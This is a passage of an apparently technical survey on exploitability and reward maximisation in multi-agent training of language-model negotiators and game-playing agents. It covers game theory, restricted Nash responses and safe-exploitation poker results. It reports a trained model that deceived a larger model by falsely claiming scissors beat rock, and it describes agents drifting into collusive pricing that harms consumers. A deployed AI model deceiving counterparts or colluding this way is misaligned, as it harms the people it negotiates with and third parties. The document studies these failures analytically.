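# Reward maximisation and exploitability in the multi-agent training of language-model agents

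## Games, payoffs and what it means to be exploitable

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the outcome with a number (the reward) and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers now use it to teach language models to haggle over prices, bid in auctions and play games against other agents, many of them also language models. The obvious reward is the agent's own payoff, such as the money it saved or the points it won, and payoff-only training uses nothing else. An agent trained this way usually earns more against the opponents it practised on, but it may also become easier to exploit, meaning that an opponent who has learned its habits can take more from it than before. Game theory has a measure of this, called exploitability, and much of the difficulty is in extending it from card games to negotiation.

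A buying agent trained by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows the problem. They trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to buy products from one kind of seller, played by the same model under a rule that it never sells below cost. The reward for a deal is the buyer's share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. If the budget is 50 dollars and the cost is 30, a deal at 35 gives the buyer 15 of the 20 dollars, for a reward of 0.75. No deal gives a reward of 0, and an over-budget or malformed offer carries a penalty of 1. Training raised the average reward from 0.01 to 0.77 on products the buyer had not seen. Against a seller played by GPT-5.4, a stronger model, the reward was 0.41. Against sellers told to beg, to insult or to refuse nearly everything, it was 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively.

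These drops do not prove a weakness in the buyer, because the stronger seller is hard on other buyers too. GPT-5.4 also fell from 0.40 to 0.18 as the buyer when it met that seller. Liu and colleagues did not train a seller against this particular buyer, so their figures do not show how much such a seller could extract from it. In one transcript, the buyer has 56 dollars to spend, opens at 10, climbs to 30, says it can go no higher and gets the deal. A seller that had met this buyer a hundred times might recognise the bluff and hold out for 50.

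### The basic terms

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. A policy (game theorists mostly write "strategy") is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which turns the conversation so far into probabilities for what comes next. Payoffs may arrive every round or only at the end, and an agent's return is its expected total payoff over the game.

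In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Two-player poker is the standard example. In a general-sum game the total can vary, and the players may do well or badly together. Haggling over a price is general-sum even though every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the buyer, because both sides lose the gain from trade if the talks collapse.

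A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given, fixed opponent. If every player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by deviating alone. The maximin value, or security value, is the most a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. It is the highest worst-case payoff among the player's policies, where a policy's worst case is its payoff against the opponent that hurts it most. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player this maximin value, which is also called the value of the game.

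In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) describe a choice between playing not to lose and playing to win. The equilibrium policy is safe, but it does not earn the highest payoff against an opponent who makes mistakes.

### Exploitability in two-player zero-sum games

Exploitability puts a number on the lack of safety. In the form that Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use for two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of a policy π is

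$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u_{\text{opp}}(\pi, \pi') - v_{\text{opp}}$$

Here u_opp(π, π′) is the opponent's expected payoff when the agent plays π and the opponent plays π′, and v_opp is the value of the game to the opponent, meaning its expected payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. The maximum is over all policies the opponent could play. Because the game is zero-sum, exploitability is also the amount by which the agent's worst-case expected payoff falls below the value of the game to the agent. It is never negative, and it is 0 for an equilibrium policy.

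In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. If the agent plays each move a third of the time, then whatever the opponent does, the agent wins a third of the rounds, draws a third and loses a third. Its expected payoff is always 0, so its exploitability is 0. If the agent always plays paper, the opponent can play scissors and win 1 every round, so the exploitability is 1. If the agent plays paper half the time and the other moves a quarter each, the opponent's best reply is still scissors, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25.

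Subtracting the game's value matters in games that favour one seat. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game often used as a test in research, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a bet per hand when both sides play perfectly. A first player that loses no more than this on average, whatever the opponent does, is unexploitable even if it loses money.

Papers also calculate exploitability in different ways. Ponsen and colleagues calculate it for a pair of policies by adding up what each player's best response would earn. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages the gain each player could make by deviating. If two players both always play paper in rock-paper-scissors, the sum is 2 and the average is 1. Both conventions are valid, but readers need to know which one each paper uses before comparing their figures.

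The drawback of uniform play is that it doesn't exploit predictable opponents. Against somebody who always plays rock, it earns 0 on average, while paper would earn 1 every round. How much safety an agent must give up for such gains depends on where its policy lies on the curve between the equilibrium and the best response.

### Against whom?

The policy that maximises reward depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy against an opponent who always plays rock is to play paper. Against a pool of three opponents, each of which always plays a different move, every policy that cannot tell them apart earns 0 on average, so the reward does not favour any of these policies. An agent playing a copy of itself also earns 0 on average whatever its policy, because the game is symmetric. Two agents that always play paper therefore score the same as two that choose moves uniformly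 at random, even though an opponent playing scissors would beat either paper player every time. Only maximising reward against the worst possible opponent selects uniform play, because every other policy loses on average to some opponent.

Training against a fixed opponent takes the fewest resources, and Liu and colleagues used this approach. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* cautions that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's quirks but remain exploitable themselves. A pool of opponents is more varied, but may still be too narrow. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers of multi-term contracts against two OpenAI models, then tested them on two buyers not used in training, a later OpenAI model (GPT-5.6-Terra) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.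 One small seller, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, improved by 0.050 on a score that runs from −0.3 to 1. However, it scored 0.175 higher against the OpenAI model than against Claude, while other versions of the same small model showed gaps of 0.032 to 0.079. There was only one test buyer from each family, so the cause could be the family or the particular model, and each seller had only one training run. Still, an average over opponents can hide the fact that a skill works against only one of them.

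Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. The opponent improves along with the agent, but an agent that plays only against its latest version can forget how to handle older ones. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their cooperative agents against opponents drawn from a store of past versions in half of the games.

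Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed defining an agent's goal according to whom it plays against. The designer picks a class of likely opponents, and the agent must come close to the best-response payoff against them. It must also reach a good equilibrium against copies of itself and get at least its security value against anyone else. They point to rock-paper-scissors tournaments, where the winners exploit others' deviations without being exploited in turn. Their algorithm meets all these requirements when the target class contains only opponents whose play never depends on what happened earlier. This narrow class excludes, for example, a negotiator whose offers depend on the last deal.

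The same dependence on opponents sits inside the algorithm that many of the language-model experiments use. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already converse; the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a reward, and an update to the model's weights makes the better attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), judges each attempt against the others in its group. Its advantage, the number that decides how strongly the update favours or discourages it, is

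$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group and std is their standard deviation. If four negotiations earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.32 and the advantages are roughly 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Implementations add a small constant below the line, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, to avoid dividing by zero when all attempts score alike. The division has a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: groups whose rewards barely differ get large advantages. Piche and colleagues leave the division out and compare each game with the mean of the other games in its group. In either version every reward comes from opponents the agent actually met in training. An opponent who would ruin the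 agent, but never turns up, has no effect on the update.

### Why the definition does not carry over

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which the zero-sum measure goes wrong. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Piche and colleagues use, the agent's first and the other player's second, the game is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
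|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Defection is also optimal by the worst-case standard, because it guarantees at least 1, the maximin value, while cooperation guarantees only 0.

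Repetition changes the picture, because players can now react to one another. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds the average payoffs per round work out as follows:

| Agent's policy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
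| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

No opponent can hold the constant defector below 1 point a round, so a worst-case measure ranks it highest. Tit-for-tat scores 0.9 because it loses the opening round to a defector. The constant defector's worst case is a tenth of a point better, but it gives up 1.6 points a round whenever it meets a partner who would have reciprocated cooperation. The constant cooperator does as well as any other strategy with cooperative partners but earns nothing from a defector.

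Part of the difficulty is that the opponent's best strategy may not be the one that hurts the agent most, whereas in a zero-sum game the two are the same. Here, a selfish opponent who knows that the game lasts ten rounds does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which leaves tit-for-tat with an average of 2.7 per round. A hostile opponent, who wants only to hurt tit-for-tat, can hold it to 0.9. Which opponent should count depends on whom the agent is likely to face, and the payoff table doesn't include that information.

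The game also no longer has a single value from which to measure the shortfall. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. Against tit-for-tat, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 now and 0 next round, while steady cooperation earns 3 in each. Alternating is better only if 5 is greater than 3 + 3δ, that is, if δ is below two thirds. Above that point, two tit-for-tat players are in an equilibrium worth 3 a round to each, and constant defection by both players is still an equilibrium, worth 1.

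*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* measures how much a player could gain by deviating. This avoids the need for a game value but can rank outcomes oddly. Mutual defection scores 0, the best possible score. Mutual cooperation in the one-round game scores 2, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so the pair that earns three times as much gets the worse score. Powers and Shoham found a related flaw in a classic standard for learning, which requires an agent to do at least as well as the best response to its opponent's moves so far. The only policy that meets this standard against tit-for-tat is to defect every time, because the standard ignores how the agent's own play affects what the opponent does next.

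Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee is "not straightforward to define in general-sum games", and instead measure robustness by playing their agents against greedy and learning opponents. Any such test is a substitute for that guarantee and can give odd results. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tested early language-model agents in a general-sum variant of the board game Diplomacy and found that a single defector could exploit the rest. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map than one, but the exploitability score fell because the metric counts only the less successful exploiter's advantage. For language models, the usual substitutes are exploiters trained against one frozen agent and fixed pools of adversarial opponents.

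The type of game an agent trains on may also affect how exploitable it is. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) predicts that agents trained on zero-sum games will be harder to exploit than agents trained on games with joint gains, because the latter agents may have learned to cooperate in a way that others can abuse. The paper gives this as a reason to study zero-sum games but does not test it.

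### Three kinds of harm

Being exploited harms an agent and whoever it acts for, whereas exploiting a weaker counterpart harms the counterpart. A low exploitability score does not rule out the second harm, because an agent can be hard to exploit and still exploit others. A constant defector, for example, gets 5 points a round from a cooperator and never gets less than 1. Piche and colleagues observed something similar in a game played through language, in which two players split coins and a private hand of rock, paper or scissors decides whose coins are worth more. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for its own payoff against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was frozen. The small model learned, among other things, to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the large model went along with it.

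Opinions differ on whether exploiting flawed opponents is a harm. In poker research it is the goal. Li and Huang want an agent that wins as much as possible from such opponents, and "safe" in their title refers only to the agent's own losses. That is reasonable in poker, where everyone has agreed to play, but harder to defend when the flawed opponent is a customer.

The remaining harm falls on people outside the game. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, describe two procurement agents that deal with each other repeatedly and drift into a pricing pattern that suits both of their employers but raises costs for consumers downstream. Neither agent exploits the other. Arumugam et al. note that a cartel can be a stable Nash equilibrium, so driving exploitability to zero would not break it up. Their training objective therefore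 has separate penalties for exploitability, collusion and costs to outsiders. The abstract lists "exploiting weaker opponents" among the failures to prevent, but the exploitability penalty measures how much a chosen list of adversaries gains over the agent, so it penalises the agent for being exploited, not for exploiting others.

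## How much safety a gain in payoff costs in zero-sum games

In a small two-player zero-sum game, we can calculate exactly how much exploitability an agent must accept to earn more from a flawed opponent, and plot the result as a curve. For each permitted exploitability ε, the curve gives the largest gain that any policy can make against that opponent, where the gain is the agent's expected payoff minus the value of the game. If a policy lies below the curve, another policy earns more against that opponent at the same exploitability.

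### The curve in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. Rock wins as often as it loses and earns 0, while scissors earns −0.25. The value of the game is 0, so if the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$, its gain is

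$$0.25\,(x_P - x_S)$$

Exploitability depends on what some other opponent could do to the same policy. An opponent who always plays scissors earns $x_P - x_R$ on average, because scissors beats paper and loses to rock. In the same way, always playing paper earns $x_R - x_S$, and always playing rock earns $x_S - x_P$. The agent's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. If it may not exceed ε, then

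$$x_P - x_S = (x_P - x_R) + (x_R - x_S) \le 2\varepsilon$$

and the gain is at most 0.5ε. The agent can earn this much by starting from uniform play and moving a probability of ε from scissors to paper, with rock left at a third.

The probability of playing scissors reaches zero at ε = 1/3, where the agent plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Beyond that point, the agent can play paper more often only by playing rock less often, which weakens its protection against scissors. With $x_S = 0$ and $x_P - x_R = \varepsilon$, the agent plays paper with probability (1 + ε)/2, and its gain is 0.125 + 0.125ε. The curve ends at ε = 1, where the agent always plays paper and gains 0.25.

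| Permitted exploitability ε | Best policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Best gain | Gain from mixing uniform play with the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.33, 0.43, 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent can therefore get two thirds of the possible gain with only one third of the maximum exploitability. To get the rest, it has to triple its exploitability.

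The last column is for an agent that, in each round, plays the best response (paper) with probability ε and uniformly otherwise. Its exploitability is ε and its gain is 0.25ε, which is half the largest gain possible at that exploitability for ε up to 1/3. Mixing gains less because it takes probability equally from rock and scissors. Scissors loses on average against this opponent, so playing it less helps, but rock breaks even and protects the agent if the opponent switches to scissors. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) treats this kind of mixing as a baseline for poker, where the trade-off is also linear.

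In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed computing the trade-off between payoff and exploitability directly. They called a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, and had the agent choose the ε-safe policy that earns the most against its model of the opponent. According to Johanson and Bowling, this calculation was infeasible in large games, and researchers had used it only in rock-paper-scissors.

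### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found policies on the curve in much larger games by changing the rules. With probability p, the opponent must follow a fixed model of its play, and otherwise it may play however it likes. The agent knows p but not which case it is in. Solving this modified game gives an equilibrium, and the agent's policy in that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium policy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. Between these values, p expresses how far the designer trusts the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a new version of a poker program that probably plays 75% of hands like the old one.

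Against the opponent who favours rock, with p = 0.75, an agent that always played paper would average 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.0625, because the free quarter of the opponent's play would be all scissors. Uniform play averages 0. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third earns 0.167 against the model and loses at most 0.333 to the free play, for an average of about 0.042. No policy does better, so this is the restricted Nash response.

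A restricted Nash response always lies on the curve. Let ε be its exploitability. The opponent cannot change its forced play, so it uses its free play to make the agent's payoff as low as possible, which is ε below the value of the game. Suppose another policy were no more exploitable and earned more against the model. It would do at least as well against the free play and better against the forced play, so it would earn more overall. That is impossible, because the restricted Nash response is by definition a best response to the two combined.

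In the modified game, the agent in effect maximises its gain minus (1 − p)/p times its exploitability, so p sets the weight of the penalty on exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, p gives only coarse control. The agent plays uniformly when p is below 2/3, plays two thirds paper and one third rock when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and plays only paper when p is above 8/9. A policy with an exploitability of 0.1 is optimal only at exactly p = 2/3, where it ties with every other policy on the first segment of the curve. Poker has many more decisions and a curve with many more corners, so p gives finer control there.

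Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They shrank the game from about 10¹⁸ states to 6.45 billion by treating similar hands as identical, and calculated best responses to seven existing poker programs. They then calculated restricted Nash responses to the same seven, choosing p to keep exploitability in the reduced game near 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.) The results for A60, a weak program, show the difference most clearly:

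| Policy | Against A60 | Worst result against eight programs | Average over the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response to A60** | 2170 | −701 | −142 |
| **Restricted Nash response to A60** | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| **Approximate equilibrium** | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The eight programs are the seven targets and the approximate equilibrium. The restricted response kept about a quarter of the winnings against A60 and almost eliminated the losses to the other programs. The best responses to the other six targets all lost to A60, even though the approximate equilibrium beats A60 comfortably. Against S1239, a stronger program with smaller weaknesses, the restricted response won 111 and the best response won 106. All seven restricted responses still lost to the approximate equilibrium, by between 11 and 45.

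In a second test, Johanson and colleagues pitted an adaptive player against two programs that other people had written and for which it had no model. The player chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing, and it won more than the approximate equilibrium did. It did poorly when given four ordinary best responses instead.

The proof that the trade-off is optimal assumes an accurate model. The designer builds the model from games the opponent has played, and some situations never come up in them. Johanson and colleagues assumed that the opponent would call in those situations, so the restricted response learned to exploit calls that the real opponent might never make. Johanson and Bowling found that, with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent more exploitable and also reduced its winnings. Their remedy, the data biased response, gives each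 situation its own p, which grows with the number of times the opponent has been observed in it. In unseen situations p is 0, so the agent prepares for the opponent's most damaging play. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the agent gained very little, but its exploitability hardly rose either.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An ε-safe agent can lose ε in every round of a repeated game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard, requiring the agent's expected total payoff to be at least what an equilibrium policy would guarantee. When the agent deviates from equilibrium, it may risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that such safe exploitation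 was impossible, but later disproved it.

The mistakes that count, called gifts, are those that earn the opponent less than it could have got against one of the agent's equilibrium policies. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns 0 against uniform play. An opponent who favours rock is exploitable, but it loses nothing by favouring rock until the agent deviates from uniform play, so the agent has no winnings to cover the risk of deviating. Under this standard, the agent must play uniformly forever and gain nothing.

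Gifts become possible if the opponent also has a fourth move that loses to rock, paper and scissors. The agent starts with a balance of 0 and plays uniformly. If the opponent plays the bad move, it gives away 1, and the agent's balance rises to 1. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so the agent can now safely play paper for a round. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance drops back to 0 and the agent returns to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2 and the agent can keep exploiting. The agent's expected total never falls below 0, even if the opponent played the bad move as bait.

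Before each round, Jeary and Turrini's algorithm calculates the best response to the current opponent model, and then how exploitable that response is. If the balance is at least as large as this exploitability, the agent plays the best response. Otherwise it plays its equilibrium policy. After the round, the balance changes by the difference between the agent's expected payoff and the value of the game. Because the update uses expected payoff, an agent that plays uniformly and happens to win five rounds in a row does not increase its balance. In poker, the opponent's policy also includes how it would play hands it was not dealt. The algorithm therefore assumes that the opponent would have played every other hand perfectly, and counts only the observed mistake.

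McCracken and Bowling had used a similar running balance, but added a small allowance each round, which they shrank over time. Jeary and Turrini object that this makes the method safe only in the limit of an infinitely long game, which is little help in a match of a few hundred hands.

### Game-playing agents from 2026

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), combines restricted responses with a safety check on each policy before the agent plays it. It begins with an equilibrium policy and counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in various kinds of situation. A habit enters the opponent model only when the data place its frequency more than ten percentage points from equilibrium, and the model uses the smallest deviation consistent with the data. The statistical test allows for repeated checking and is designed to keep the chance of any false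 alarm during the match to at most 5%. The program then calculates restricted responses at several values of p and computes the exploitability of each exactly by working through the whole game tree. The agent plays a response only if its exploitability is within a budget fixed in advance.

This check does not use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push its expected loss over the budget. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, apart from a small numerical error in the value of the game. It is looser than the one Ganzfried and Sandholm aimed for because it applies to each hand separately. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent's expected loss over an 800-hand match could in principle reach 120 chips.

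Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They used 24 scripted opponents, some with one or two glaring errors and others with slight biases throughout their play. These are the average gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each 800-hand match, in chips per hand:

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| **CS-RNR, budget 0.15** | 0.209 | 0.150 |
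| **Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5** | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| **Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model** | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| **Best response to the true opponent** | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The coin toss earned slightly more than CS-RNR but at nearly 14 times the exploitability. Mixing had the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors, on a smaller scale. Even when the model is close to equilibrium, the best response to it can be an extreme policy, and the agent plays that policy half the time. A fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well as CS-RNR and stayed within the budget, so most of the benefit came from the restricted response itself. However, a fixed p does not enforce the budget, and on a subset of six opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded it by 65%.

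CS-RNR also lost little to opponents designed to trap it. One played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. In 36,000 test hands across three games, the agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than numerical error.

Because of this caution, CS-RNR collected only 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have won. It needs many hands to confirm a slight bias. In a separate test on the 12 opponents with slight biases, CS-RNR began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. It also failed to exploit even large errors if they came up rarely. In a bigger version of Leduc, three opponents each had an error worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter,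 and CS-RNR won nothing extra from any of them in 800 hands.

Two other agents from 2026 use neural networks to learn how to adapt, and the only evidence that they are safe comes from measurements. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to recognise and exploit opponents in Leduc poker. The agent first plays an equilibrium policy while learning to predict its opponent's actions. It then learns to imitate a mix of equilibrium play and the best response to that opponent. The mix contains more of the best response when the opponent is more exploitable, and for the weakest opponents it contains only the best response.

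On 12 opponents that were not in the training set, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand more than an equilibrium policy given the same cards. Much of this gain came from one opponent, a reckless raiser from whom it won an extra 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12, and the largest shortfall, 0.171, came against a player that called slightly too often. When the opponent was itself an equilibrium policy, StratFormer did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play. In a shorter test, a version trained only on best responses had almost the same average gain but lost twice as much to the equilibrium policy.

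Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their agent uses a transformer to read every earlier hand against the same opponent. It trains against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of old versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Leduc, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the flawed players it had trained against, compared with roughly 0.5 for a baseline trained only in the league. It did equally well against 12 flawed players it had never met. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell by half, so much of the gain came from adapting to the opponent.

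Both papers call their agents safe or robust because they lose little to an equilibrium policy. This is a weak test of exploitability, since an agent that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors would pass it. In poker, the test will detect blunders that lose money even to an equilibrium policy, but it may miss a pattern that only a determined opponent would exploit. AlphaExploitem did train against old versions of itself that could adapt, but none of the flawed players it was tested against learns from what the agent does, so an opponent that sets a trap could still do much better. Caen and colleagues leave formal limits on the agent's losses to future work.

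All three agents are specialised for small games. StratFormer and AlphaExploitem play only poker, and Li and Huang also tested CS-RNR on Liar's Dice, a game of bidding on hidden dice. The agents choose among a few betting or bidding actions and cannot hold a conversation, so their results do not show how a general language model would behave after training to exploit its opponents.

### What the guarantees require

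The guarantees measure losses relative to the value of the game, which nobody knows exactly in large games. Jeary and Turrini instead use the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy, so that exploiting an opponent never lowers the agent's guarantee. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that the traditional standard is too strict when the starting policy is already exploitable, and proposes that adapting to an opponent should not make the agent more exploitable. Both standards are sensible, but an agent that starts out badly exploitable can meet them and still be badly exploitable.

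The game must also be zero-sum. The proof for restricted Nash responses relies on the opponent harming the agent as much as possible when free to choose its play, which follows from self-interest only if one side's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) addresses general-sum games by modelling an opponent that is hostile with a probability the designer chooses and otherwise selfish, playing a best response to the agent. The agent plays a best response to this mixture.

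His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a narrow bridge. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. A hostile opponent always drives straight, even when this lowers their own payoff. If the chance of meeting one is above 10%, the agent should always swerve, and if it is lower, the agent can keep its equilibrium policy. This approach does not limit the agent's losses. An agent that swerves 90% of the time expects −1.9 against a driver who never swerves, whereas always swerving would guarantee at least −1. The designer also has to supply the probability of hostility, and finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Damer and Gini extend restricted responses to general-sum games with an explicit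 safety margin, but only for two-player games in which both players act once, at the same time.

Finally, someone must be able to calculate a best response to the agent. Li and Huang do this in about three milliseconds in Leduc. Johanson and colleagues could do it only in a reduced version of fixed-bet Texas Hold'em, and they caution that exploitability in the full game may differ. Ponsen and colleagues speed up the search for restricted Nash responses by sampling parts of the game tree, though they too simplify the full game. When two language models negotiate, each can write almost anything at every turn, so no program can search through all the replies to find the one that hurts the agent most.

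## Measuring exploitability in language-model agents

Without an exhaustive search, researchers test a language model against a limited set of opponents and see how much those opponents gain. The main methods, from strictest to loosest, are:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Relation to true exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact best response** | The agent's probabilities at every decision in a small game | The most any opponent can gain | Equal |
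| **Fitted opponent** | A sample of the agent's choices | The gain from the best reply to that sample, measured on fresh choices | Lower bound, apart from sampling error |
| **Trained exploiter** | A frozen agent and many practice games against it | The exploiter's gain after training | Lower bound |
| **Fixed pool** | A list of adversarial strategies | The gain of the most successful one | Lower bound, often far too low |
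| **Hostile personas** | Prompts that tell a model to bully, beg or stall | The change in either side's payoff | Lower bound only if it is the persona's own gain |

Any opponent's gain against an agent is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability because the best response, by definition, gains at least as much. A high score therefore proves that an agent is exploitable, but an exploitable agent may also score low if the test opponents are weak. A negotiation has no game value to measure gains from, so researchers must choose a reference payoff, and the bound applies to gains over that payoff.

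### Exact best responses

Kuhn poker is small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. Each player holds one of three cards and may have to act at two points in the betting, which makes six situations per player. A researcher could present each situation to a language model a few hundred times, record how often it bets or calls, and calculate the best response to those frequencies. The exploitability estimate would tend to be slightly too high, because the best response would also exploit chance patterns in the sample.

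*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reports exact exploitability for programs that a language model wrote, but not for the model itself. The programs choose moves by simulating the rest of the game. In Leduc poker, the best combination of components had an exploitability of 0.907, averaged over the two players. Adding a component that uses the opponent's bets to guess its hidden cards raised this to 1.207, and the same component also increased exploitability in Liar's Dice. Such guesses can help against an ordinary player, but a worst-case opponent can bet in ways that make them wrong.

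### Opponents fitted to observed choices

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With a base prize of 10 dollars and a top prize of 80, the payoffs in dollars are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
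| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because any other frequency would let Column earn more by always choosing the same side. The size of Row's top prize doesn't change this frequency, since Column's payoffs don't depend on it. The prize instead affects how often Column plays Left, which is one time in eight. Top and Bottom are then both worth 18.75 dollars to Row, and Column earns 15.

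A Row player who tries for the highest payoff by always playing Top is easy to exploit. Column can always play Right and earn 20, a third more than in equilibrium, while Row gets only 10.

Foster used three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The top prize was 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize. The models made each decision in a fresh conversation, and each prompt had 12 versions that varied the letters standing for the actions and their order. When the models reasoned before answering and the top prize was 8 times the base, each model chose Top in at least 95% of its replies as Row. In an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, 96% of people also chose Top.

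To measure exploitability, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves. The opponent picked the single action that did best against one half and played it against the other, so that chance patterns in the first half would not inflate its measured gain. Because the game is not zero-sum, the measure is the opponent's percentage gain over its own equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. Foster repeated the test with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 whenever the model called it.

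| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.9% | 6.6% |

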